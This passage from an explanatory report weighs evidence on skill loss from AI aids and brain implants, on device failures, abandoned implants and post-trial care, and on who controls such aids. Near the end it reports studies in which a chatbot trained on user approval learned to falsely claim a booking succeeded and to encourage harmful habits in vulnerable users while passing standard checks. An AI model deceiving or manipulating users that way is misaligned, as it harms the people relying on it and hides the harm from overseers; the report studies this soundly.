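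Such trials have to be large. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 20 points, a trial needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point decline, and about 700 per group to detect a 3-point decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which met minimum requirements for statistical power.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses a natural comparison rather than a randomised experiment, drawing on millions of records from a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. Students began to spend less time on the kinds of problem that a chatbot can easily answer. Their scores on these problems rose when they were unsupervised and fell in supervised tests. A general decline in effort would not by itself explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

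Researchers cannot detect atrophy from records of chatbot conversations alone, because those records contain only aided work. Fan also distinguishes the help people receive from how they use it. A trial can assign some people a chatbot that gives answers and others one that gives only hints, but none of the trials Fan reviews assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. Evidence that one way of using AI is safer than another is therefore weaker than evidence about the overall effect of access to AI.

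### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence from working life comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the program in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when it was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for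 patients' age and sex.

With the program on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. If 28.4% stands in for the comparison score, the benefit was −3.1 points, the atrophy 6.0 and the dependence gap 2.9. Chance could explain the difference between 28.4% and 25.3%. Still, anyone who compared days with the program to days without it would have thought it useful, even though the centres were doing no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has also happened in randomised trials of such programs, where the average gain was 8.1 points. If the doctors in those trials were already used to the program, the trials partly measured the dependence gap instead of the benefit.

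But the 28.4% from the first period is a poor substitute for a real comparison group. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the study's procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The fall was also much larger among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's fall could be due to chance, and part of the women's fall may have been because their earlier rate was unusually high by chance.

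*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays another criticism, that the number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the number fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, the same proportion as the main measure. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per patient, which is more reassuring, though they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

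*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other study that directly measured doctors' skill after exposure to AI. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after they used a similar program. It measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the program and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the before and after figures were about the same once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors.

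This is good news, but it does not refute the Polish result. The program had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it, and their results are compatible with a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors might have improved more without the program in the two years or so between their first and final colonoscopies in the study, and there was no group of similar doctors who never used it. Pedersen and colleagues make much the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, had welcomed that study as reassuring.

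### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

Random assignment is easier in schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classes over four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could ask GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers.

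Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better on the practice problems than the comparison group, then 17% worse on an exam without AI. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better on the practice problems and about the same as the comparison group on the exam. The practice problems and the exam were different tests, so adding 48 and 17 to get a dependence gap would be wrong. The exam result alone is enough to show atrophy, though these pupils were still learning the material and probably mostly failed to gain skill.

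Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", and that the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm. Fan is more cautious, because failing to detect a loss does not prove there was none. The tutor also helped much less than the practice scores suggest. Pupils who used it solved more than twice as many practice problems as classmates who worked alone but, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out, did no better on the exam.

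Four sessions at one school cannot show what a year of use would do. Fan describes a longer-term result from Barcaui's trial of 120 people. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the comparison group on a surprise test 45 days later.

### Adults after the help ends

Several randomised experiments tested adults after they had used AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people access to a chatbot while they worked on fraction problems or reading questions, then removed it without warning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers use an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant, then quizzed them on the library. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative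 AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay about it, then tested everyone without AI.

| Experiment | Unaided score after AI use (U) | Comparison group (C) | Atrophy (C − U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 17 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 6 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 76% | 89% | 13 |
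| Shen and Tamkin, coding quiz | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 63.5% | 56.3% | −7.2 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 53.9% | 50.0% | −3.9 |

The 17-point difference in Liu and colleagues' first experiment is probably an overestimate. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, which removed this bias, and the difference shrank to six points.

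People who had used the chatbot also gave up more often. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, while the comparison group skipped 11%. In the reading experiment, the rates were 8% and 1%. In the second fractions experiment, they were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues may have measured missed practice and a drop in motivation rather than the kind of atrophy that might build up over years. People are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. The comparison group had just worked through about a dozen similar problems alone, whereas 61% of the chatbot users in the second experiment said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. Pay did not depend on getting the answers right, so people annoyed at losing the chatbot had little reason to try. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they do not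 know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

Shen and Tamkin's developers were learning something new, so again the loss was mostly knowledge they never acquired. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster on average. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone at work and grouped the AI users by how they used the assistant. Developers who asked it for explanations, or questioned it about code it had written, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. Those who relied on it to write or fix the code averaged between 24% and 39%. But these averages come from only 26 people divided among six patterns of use, and the more able or curious developers may have asked more questions.

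Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand code that AI has written for them. They asked 54 computing students to build a simple game. Half had an agent that edited the code directly, and the others had a chatbot that supplied only short, general snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate code but understood it much less well. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, its users did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. After adjustment for this difference, they did worse. Both groups had AI, so the experiment does not measure the effect of using AI compared with using none.

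Contractor and Reyes found that using AI improved what students could do unaided, which may be because of how the students spent their time. Both groups studied for about the same time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information. At home, they might have finished the essay sooner and done something else. The students also used AI differently from most of Liu and colleagues' participants. Only 9% of the AI users mainly had it do the work for them, and the essays this subgroup wrote a week later were no better than those of students who had not had AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, likewise links weaker progress to help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

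AI can also build skill when it leaves the task to the person. Fan describes a trial with 968 people who practised responding with empathy while an AI system judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation.

All these experiments involved brief use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of heavy reliance on AI during practice were associated with slower skill growth among most of them, but not among those who had competed in elite contests. The study is observational, so the strongest programmers may have been improving anyway.

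### Practice, effort and self-knowledge

Lack of practice is the simplest explanation for atrophy. Psychologists have found that people often retain more when practice feels harder because they have to recall things and correct their own mistakes. Fan argues that an assistant that takes over these parts of a task also removes the chance to learn from them. Lack of practice explains the results from the Turkish school and Shen and Tamkin's developers well, but it explains the Polish doctors' results poorly. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still examined almost half their patients without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months.

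The doctors may have stopped looking so hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers on X-rays when they expected AI support. Doctors who get used to waiting for the program to mark something could keep doing so on days when it is off. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two colonoscopy studies can be reconciled if this habit fades after doctors stop using the program for good, as it might. If they are right, a doctor who still uses the program regularly would score lower on a day without it than a few months after giving it up.

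Liu and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why people give up sooner. They suggest that someone who gets used to having answers in seconds finds unaided work more tiring than before, and so hands more of it to AI. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem alone do not find out what they are capable of. They did not test either idea directly.

Some evidence goes against the idea about self-knowledge. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study reported that they understood their code less well with the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who had used it gave roughly accurate estimates on average, while those who had not were too optimistic. At least some users seem to know roughly what they are giving up and think it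 is worth it.

### From healthy users to impaired ones

Almost all these participants were healthy, and many were learning something for the first time, while someone like Helen is losing skills she has had for decades. That loss limits how much harm an extender can do to her skills, since atrophy can never be greater than the comparison score. If people at her stage of the disease can do only five tasks in 100 without help, the glasses can cause her to lose the ability to do five at most.

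But Helen's remaining skills may matter more to her than a few exam marks do to a student. A Turkish pupil who did badly in the exam could revise, but Helen may be unable to relearn a skill she loses, so even a small loss could be permanent.

Explanations based on effort may not apply to her either. Liu and colleagues' participants could do fractions and sometimes chose not to, whereas she reads her visitor's name off the glasses because she cannot remember it. An aid may even give her more practice by helping her finish tasks she would otherwise have abandoned. In the Sussex test, most of the gain in naming objects remained an hour after the glasses came off.

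Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, with over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weak evidence about AI extenders, because the studies covered technology in general, and because people whose memory is starting to fail may give up their devices, which would produce the same association. The tests of COACH and CrossSense were far too short to show whether years of use weaken the remaining abilities of people with dementia, so this is still unknown. The results from students and doctors are a reason to measure the effect in people with dementia, but they can't be used to estimate it.

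### The comparison with spectacles

Many people can barely read without their spectacles, and almost nobody thinks they should practise doing so. Even if wearing spectacles for years had slightly weakened someone's eyes, it would hardly matter if they could easily replace them. On this view, Helen's ten points of atrophy are no more of a problem than weakened eyes would be, as long as she always has her glasses.

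van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, take a similar view of doctors. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as making sure that they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it with the use of calculators and autopilot. The history of calculators gives them some support. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills. However, a calculator leaves its user to decide which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can take over the reasoning as well.

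Others regard the loss as a harm even if the aid never fails. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who cannot do fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a device can do fractions for her. An adult may also value an ability for its own sake. Someone who used to know every street in her town may miss that knowledge even though her phone always gets her home. These are good reasons to protect skills that people care about or need in order to learn others, but they do not apply to every skill, since few adults would mind having forgotten long division.

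For skills that matter mainly for their results, the size of the harm depends partly on how often the person has to manage without the aid. Let q be the share of tasks that Helen has to do without her glasses. Her average score is then:

80(1 − q) + 40q = 80 − 40q

This is higher than the 50 she would have scored if she had never owned them, as long as q is below 75%. If they fail 1% of the time, she gains 30 points on 99% of tasks and loses 10 on the rest. To cancel the benefit, each point lost would have to matter about 300 times as much as each point gained. That is plainly not the case for making coffee, but it easily could be for a pilot whose automation fails during a landing, since a small loss of skill then might kill everyone on board.

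Autopilot is an awkward example of harmless reliance. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens the skills they need when it stops: keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice without AI.

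People may also need the skill while the aid is working. A programmer who can no longer read code well may miss more of an agent's mistakes, whereas someone with poor eyesight can still tell that a lens is cracked. Shen and Tamkin's result on finding errors is therefore more worrying than a similar result on remembering commands would have been. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) similarly argues that outside aids are not harmful in themselves, and that the danger lies in handing over judging and checking without any structure for doing so.

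A more accurate extender may be safer overall even if its users check it less well, as long as the remaining errors are no harder to spot and no more serious. But a doctor whose program finds every obvious adenoma still has to find the flat, pale ones it misses, and those are the ones she most needs practice to spot.

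## What happens when an extender fails or its maker stops supporting it?

In the calculation for Helen, every failure meant that the glasses stopped working, she knew it, and she scored 40 instead of 80. If the glasses showed the wrong name beside a visitor's face, she could be worse off than if they had stopped. Extenders fail in several ways, which differ mainly in what the user notices.

| Kind of failure | What happens | What the user notices |
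|---|---|---|
| Sudden stop | A battery, cable or connection fails | The help disappears at once, sometimes after a warning sound |
| Silent error | The extender gives a wrong output that looks normal | Nothing, unless harm follows or someone else spots it |
| Slow decline | Sensors, electrodes or the user's own signals get worse | More retries and corrections, which are easy to blame on tiredness or illness |
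| Change through an update | New software behaves differently from the old | Unfamiliar prompts, and mistakes in new places |
| Withdrawal | The maker or study team ends support or has the device removed | Perhaps nothing until a part breaks, or else a date for surgery |

A slow decline in an extender's performance is hard to notice as it happens, and its cause can remain uncertain afterwards, as it did for the woman with ALS whose implant gradually stopped recognising her clicks.

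An update can do harm even if it makes the extender more accurate. Suppose an interactive translator gets 5% of sentences wrong, and a regular user knows its usual errors well enough to catch four in five. She misses errors in 1% of sentences. An update then cuts the error rate to 3%, but the errors now appear where she doesn't expect them, and she catches only half. She now misses errors in 1.5% of sentences, although the maker's tests would show an improvement. She will probably learn the new version's usual errors in time, but someone with dementia may not.

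### How often a reliable aid fails

Suppose Helen's glasses give her 40 prompts a day, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance of an error-free day is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. At least one prompt is wrong on the other 33% of days, or roughly 121 days a year. At 99.9% reliability, this falls to about 4% of days, or 14 days a year. To have only one such day a year, she would need prompts that are right about 99.993% of the time.

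In practice, failures tend to cluster. A flat battery, for example, stops every prompt until someone charges it. If all the failures came as whole days without the glasses, 99% reliability would mean fewer than four bad days a year instead of 121, though Helen would have no help at all on those days. A whole day's failure would at least be obvious, and her daughter could come over. One wrong prompt among 39 right ones is harder to guard against. Even if Helen or someone near her caught nine in ten scattered errors, the 99% reliable glasses would still leave about 15 unnoticed errors a year. To plan for failures, a family therefore needs to know whether they are scattered and how many anyone would notice, as well as the reliability percentage.

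### More to lose than before

Barbara Campbell, who is blind, had used a retinal implant for four years when it shut down in a New York subway station at rush hour. Science Friday, drawing on an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that she was changing trains and had almost reached the stairs when she heard some beeps, and the patches of light and dark that the implant gave her vanished. On Lighthouse Guild's *On Tech & Vision Podcast*, Campbell said that the implant had let her see the lines of a crosswalk and find the pole that marked her bus stop. An aid that makes it easier to go out also makes it more likely that the user will be somewhere difficult when it fails, though Campbell may well have travelled alone without hers.

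The same can happen at home. Suppose Helen used to cook only when her daughter was there, but now lives alone with the glasses and cooks twice a day, or 730 times a year. If she forgets to turn off the hob after one meal in 20, and the glasses remind her 99% of the times she forgets, she will leave it on with no reminder about once every three years. The glasses make cooking alone far safer, but she didn't cook alone before she had them.

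The dependence gap, A − U, doesn't measure this extra risk, because it compares scores on the same task in the same surroundings. By the time the glasses fail, Helen's daughter may have moved to another city and the neighbours may have stopped looking in. It might take months to arrange a carer after the glasses suddenly stop working. Helen could reasonably accept this risk in return for several more years in her own home, but she and her family should consider it when they decide.

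### Implants that outlived their support

Campbell's implant was an Argus II, made by the US company Second Sight. According to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, in 2013 it became the first artificial vision device approved by the FDA. More than 350 people worldwide received one. Second Sight began to phase it out in 2019 and then almost collapsed, as Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports. In March 2020 the company announced that it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees. According to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*, it stopped offering upgrades then, but its website still advertised them.

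After Second Sight ended support for its implants, users would keep their artificial vision only until a part broke. In November 2020, the processing unit that Jeroen Perk wore outside his body failed. He lost his artificial vision and got no help from the company, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes obsolete tech leaves patients in the dark*. Another user, Ross Doerr, said the company had not contacted any patients after its financial difficulties that year. Perk considered having the implant removed but eventually got spare parts through other users, according to Eagle Roar's *Patients with bionic eyes fear for sight as company discontinues technology*. Second Sight said its smaller workforce could not maintain the earlier level of support. It later offered to help users remotely and said it still had a few spare processing units and glasses.

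The Argus II used little AI, but anyone who wears AI glasses depends on a company for parts and software in the same way. Argus II users could keep using the device for a while because they had the processing unit with them. An extender that runs on its maker's servers stops working for everyone on the day the maker shuts them down. CrossSense processes data locally, so a move to the cloud would make its wearers more dependent on the company's survival.

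Autonomic Technologies, another US company, made an implant for cluster headaches, which cause severe pain around one eye. *Abandoned* (Drew, 2022), a feature in *Nature*, profiles one user, Markus Möllmann-Bohle. When he feels pressure building around his left eye, he presses a button on a remote control and holds it to his cheek in a sling he made himself. The remote sends radio waves to the implant, which sends electrical pulses into a bundle of nerve cells. The pulses keep his pain manageable.

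The company ran out of money in late 2019, according to the University of Basel's *Help in a technological no man's land*, and more than 700 people could no longer use the software that controls the implant. Neurotech Reports, an industry newsletter, attributes the closure to regulatory fraud. Both accounts could be true. Hackaday's *What Happens When Implants Become Abandonware* (2022) describes how some users tried to keep their devices working themselves, while others went back to less effective drugs. Even a worn-out battery in a remote control can be a serious problem because it may be hard to replace, according to the French news site Next INpact.

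Shortly after the company went out of business, The Lancet Neurology published a promising study of 93 patients who had used the implant, and another firm bought the company's intellectual property to revive the product. Good trial results therefore don't guarantee that a device will still have a maker in five years.

Large, financially healthy companies drop products too. When Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, an app that helped blind people find their way by sound, it published the code so other developers could build their own versions. To switch, users had to hear about one of these versions, install it and trust it in traffic. Published code would help someone with a broken implant much less, because they may also need a part, a surgeon and a clinician who knows the settings.

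### Losing an implant to surgery

In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman who had lived with severe epilepsy for decades, received an experimental brain implant that warned her of seizures. AusDoc's *What happens when medical device companies ‘abandon’ patients with experimental brain implants?* says the implant changed her life. Two years later, its maker went bankrupt and surgeons removed the implant against her will, according to Entrevue's *Brain implants in trials*. Some medical ethicists have called the removal a possible violation of her fundamental rights.

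Hannah Galvin, another Australian with epilepsy, was relieved to lose her implant. The device, made by NeuroVista, was also meant to warn of seizures, and it went off so often that she assumed it was faulty. The warnings were accurate, but they were too frequent to be of use to her. She was having more than 100 seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known. She told AFP, in Euronews' *How does it feel to live with a cerebral implant?* (2023), that it felt as though someone else was in her head. A rule that every participant keeps their implant would have suited Leggett but made Galvin's life worse.

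Ian Burkhart, whom a diving accident left paralysed at 19, received an implant in 2014 that let him move his hand well enough to pour beads from a bottle. It worked only in the laboratory, where a cable connected his head to a computer that controlled a sleeve of electrodes on his arm. In MIT Technology Review's *How it feels to have a life-changing brain implant removed* (2023), he recalls that funding became uncertain after about five years. The team told him that the implant would have to come out but could be put back once there was money, which would have meant two more brain operations.

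Burkhart kept the implant until 2021, when the skin around the cable became infected and surgeons took it out. He called it "a really sad time", though the loss was easier because he had used the device for only a few hours a week. T15 would lose far more if his implant stopped working, because he speaks through it for most of the day and uses it to do a full-time job.

### When stimulation stops

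A person who loses a decoder can no longer do what it made possible, and when a deep brain stimulator stops, the symptoms it suppressed also return. Clinicians often switch a stimulator off briefly to see how much it is helping. In Parkinson's disease, tremor typically returns within minutes, slowness and stiffness over the next hour or so, and problems with walking and posture over several hours.

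Symptoms sometimes come back worse than they were before treatment. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this in people with essential tremor and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). One of the OCD studies looked at patients whose device batteries had run down, and another found that mood symptoms rebounded after treatment stopped suddenly.

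If symptoms return to where they would have been without the implant, U equals C. A rebound lowers U below C, at least temporarily, even though the person has not lost a skill through lack of practice. In Parkinson's disease, people can easily mistake the progression of the illness for a rebound.

Someone whose hand starts shaking will soon suspect that the stimulator has failed. A patient with OCD or depression may instead think that life is going badly or that the illness has returned, and low mood can make it harder to call the clinic. A doctor who does not check the battery may also mistake the effects of a sudden stop for a relapse.

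### What people with implants ask for

People who have lived with experimental devices set out their own terms in the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), published on 10 November. Burkhart founded the coalition. He and other members worked out the recommendations in a year of online discussions with two Canadian academics, Amanda van Beinum and Jennifer Chandler, who helped to organise and draft them. They cover 13 areas, from finding out about a trial to care after it ends. The Ukrainian financial news site Minfin reports the main requests about the end of a trial:

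- Maintenance: the research team should settle in advance who will look after the device and what will happen if the study ends early. If the device is helping someone, the team should consider letting them go on using it.
- Payment: the team should also settle in advance who will pay for this support.
- Notice: participants should hear early about a possible removal and have time to prepare for the operation.
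- Reserve fund: there should be money set aside to pay for removal if someone needs it.
- Secrecy: non-disclosure agreements may protect trade secrets and unpublished results, but they should be clear and narrow. None should stop a participant from talking to doctors, lawyers, regulators or ethics committees, or from reporting a safety problem or mistreatment.

The coalition also wants researchers to maintain devices for a "reasonable period" after a trial, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. That could mean six months or ten years. The coalition asks each team to name someone who will pay, but does not say who that should be. The reserve fund could work against participants if it covers only removal, because a team that ran short would have money to take a device out but none to keep it running.

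Only six members of the coalition took part, and nobody has to follow their recommendations. Chandler calls the document "version one", and the group plans to revise it every two years and hopes the field will eventually adopt a binding code. Burkhart told MIT Technology Review that strict secrecy agreements are not very common in these trials, so the request about them is mostly a precaution.

The requests about removal address a more immediate problem: a participant who faces brain surgery if he leaves a study is in a weak position to object to new terms. J. Galen Buckwalter, one of the four members who led the work, has six chips in his brain for a study by Caltech and the University of Southern California. Antena 3's *Ale cui sunt gândurile tale?*, relaying The New York Times, reports that he refused to sign a new consent form because he wanted rights over his brain data. He knew that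 if the researchers excluded him, the study's rules required another operation to remove the chips. The study's leader declined to discuss individual participants.

### Cost, risk and old hardware

Researchers reply that many trial implants were never meant to be permanent. Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon who runs speech implant trials in San Francisco, says in MIT Technology Review's *The tricky ethics of brain implants and informed consent* (2023) that his team makes this clear to participants before they join. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that nobody warned them, but it is less convincing as a complete answer, because people who agree to give up a device in five years do not yet know what it will be like to have it.

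Higgins, Blakely and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research*, asked an Australian panel of 24 experts, three from industry, how to handle the end of a trial. They accept that participants cannot always keep using a device, because the trial may show no benefit, safety problems may stop it early, or the product may never make enough money to stay on the market. The panel agreed that participants must know before surgery whether the team plans to remove the device, who will provide care afterwards, and whether the trial will pay for a removal and for how long. It did not agree on everything that "fully" informing someone requires. Only 14 panellists voted in the final survey, and the panel included nobody who had used such an implant. Its conclusions are still close to the coalition's, which suggests that planning before surgery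 is not controversial.

Funding is harder to agree on. Replacing a battery can cost more than $15,000, according to the news agency UNB, and insurers usually won't pay for experimental devices. If 20 people each need a new battery every five years for 20 years, the bill comes to at least $1.2 million at today's prices, excluding the cost of a programmer and clinic visits. The cost of ongoing support per person also rises when a device has few users. If a few engineers and a stock of parts cost $700,000 a year, that is $2,000 per person for 350 users but $35,000 for 20. Minfin cites a count of at least 138 people who have received a BCI for long-term use since 1998, spread across many different designs.

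GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that developers may lack the money or the will to support people after a trial. Common standards for parts could make repairs easier, but GAO warns they could also burden developers and hold back new designs. Researchers at a 2022 workshop held by the NIH BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, listed what participants may need, including emergency care, compatible software, spare parts and surgery. They found it was unclear who was responsible for providing and paying for these.

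Researchers now seem to do much of the work of supporting implants after a trial. Foulkes and colleagues write that participants almost always lose access to maintenance and care when a trial ends. A survey of people who had worked on implant trials, also cited by Minfin, found that every participant had kept the implant in two-thirds of completed studies, and that research teams most often took responsibility for further support. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can keep an implant without any guarantee that someone will maintain it. A team that helps out of goodwill may also lose its grant or move to another university.

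Makers can also have medical reasons to withdraw old hardware. Materials change inside the body, and a company that finds a fault in a device may not want people to keep using it. Synchron, for example, is improving hardware that is already implanted in its first wireless users. But removing a device requires another operation, which has its own risks, and there is little evidence on whether removal is safer than leaving an old device in place. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that long-term follow-up is incomplete and that data from removed devices are scarce.

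A device that no longer helps its user also differs from one that still works but no longer has a maker to support it. Surgeons gave the woman with ALS a new transmitter while they could still get one, and it let her keep calling for help for more than two years.

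## Who controls an extender, and can it steer the person who uses it?

An extender can mislead its user even when it works well and the company behind it is financially sound. Several people besides the user can usually change what it does, and the user may see only the result.

| Who | What they can change | What the user may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| User | Settings, notes, and the corrections the software learns from | That a careless correction has taught it a mistake |
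| Carer | Reminders, alerts, and the names attached to faces | That a name or reminder has gone |
| Clinician | The limits and thresholds of a stimulator | Why their mood or movement feels different |
| Maker | The software, its targets and what the free version includes | That familiar-looking advice now serves another purpose |
| Cloud provider | Stored records and the AI model that answers | That a different model is answering, or that records have changed |
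| Intruder | Potentially any of these | Potentially all of it |

In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink imagine an intruder who opens Otto's notebook while he sleeps and changes the museum's address from 53rd Street to 43rd. Otto trusts the notebook, so he goes to 43rd Street. An extender's maker can do much the same without breaking in. *Hallucinating with AI* retells Clowes's example in which Otto keeps his favourite places in New York in a cloud app. The company changes the free version to show the ten most popular places instead, and Otto visits them, thinking he chose them himself.

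Relatives can do this too, with good intentions. If Helen's daughter suspects that a neighbour is after her mother's money, she could delete the neighbour's name from the glasses, and Helen would no longer recognise an old friend.

Some hidden changes are harmless. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that shows facts about women's basketball to its user. If the maker fixes a bug that was producing wrong answers, the user's beliefs change without her knowledge, but she would hardly object. It matters more whose purpose a change serves than whether it is hidden, and the purpose is hard to find out. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, people outside the big AI companies know little about how the companies configure their assistants or how often they alter them. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could deliberately program an AI adviser to nudge users towards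 whatever suits the company or its partners.

### How a target becomes steering

An extender can also start to steer its user without anyone intending it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry about extenders that monitor a person to find whatever intervention most improves some measure, which they think can degenerate into manipulation. It could happen like this:

1. The software records each suggestion and what the person did next.
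2. It uses these records to predict how this person will respond to other suggestions.
3. It picks the suggestions that should score best on its target, such as minutes of use or the share of prompts the person follows.
4. The person's habits shift towards what it suggests, and the new habits go into the records.

Suppose the software in Helen's glasses is designed to maximise the share of prompts she follows. She follows 90% of prompts to watch television and 40% of prompts to take a walk. If a walk does her five times as much good as a television programme, a prompt to walk is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to her, and a prompt to watch television is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The software will still suggest television, because 90% is more than 40%. After a winter indoors, Helen may follow only 25% of prompts to walk, which makes the software even less likely to suggest walks. As it suggests more television,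 the share of prompts she follows will rise, and her daughter, looking at the figures, would think Helen was getting on better with the glasses.

An extender that has learned a person's past behaviour can also make it harder for them to change. Clowes and colleagues imagine someone who starts a diet while their extender, trained on their old habits, keeps showing them takeaway offers. The extender may eventually adjust, but it makes the first weeks of the diet harder.

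*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that produced this kind of drift. The researchers took a small chatbot that already had safety training and trained it further to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, where a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, where users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, it learned to provide that encouragement.

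The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to exploit, giving them background details that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect this. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

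Other AI models simulated the users in this experiment, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. But there is evidence that real users sometimes approve of responses that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent personal messages that the chatbot had written and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A company that trained an extender only on users' approval could therefore make it worse for some of the users who rate it highly.

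### What checking can catch

Users can protect themselves by checking suggestions before they act on them. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions a day, 5 of which go against the user's interest, and a check catches 80% of the bad ones. If b is the number of bad suggestions, c the share of all suggestions that the user checks, and d the share of bad ones that a check catches, then:

bad suggestions that slip through = b(1 − cd)

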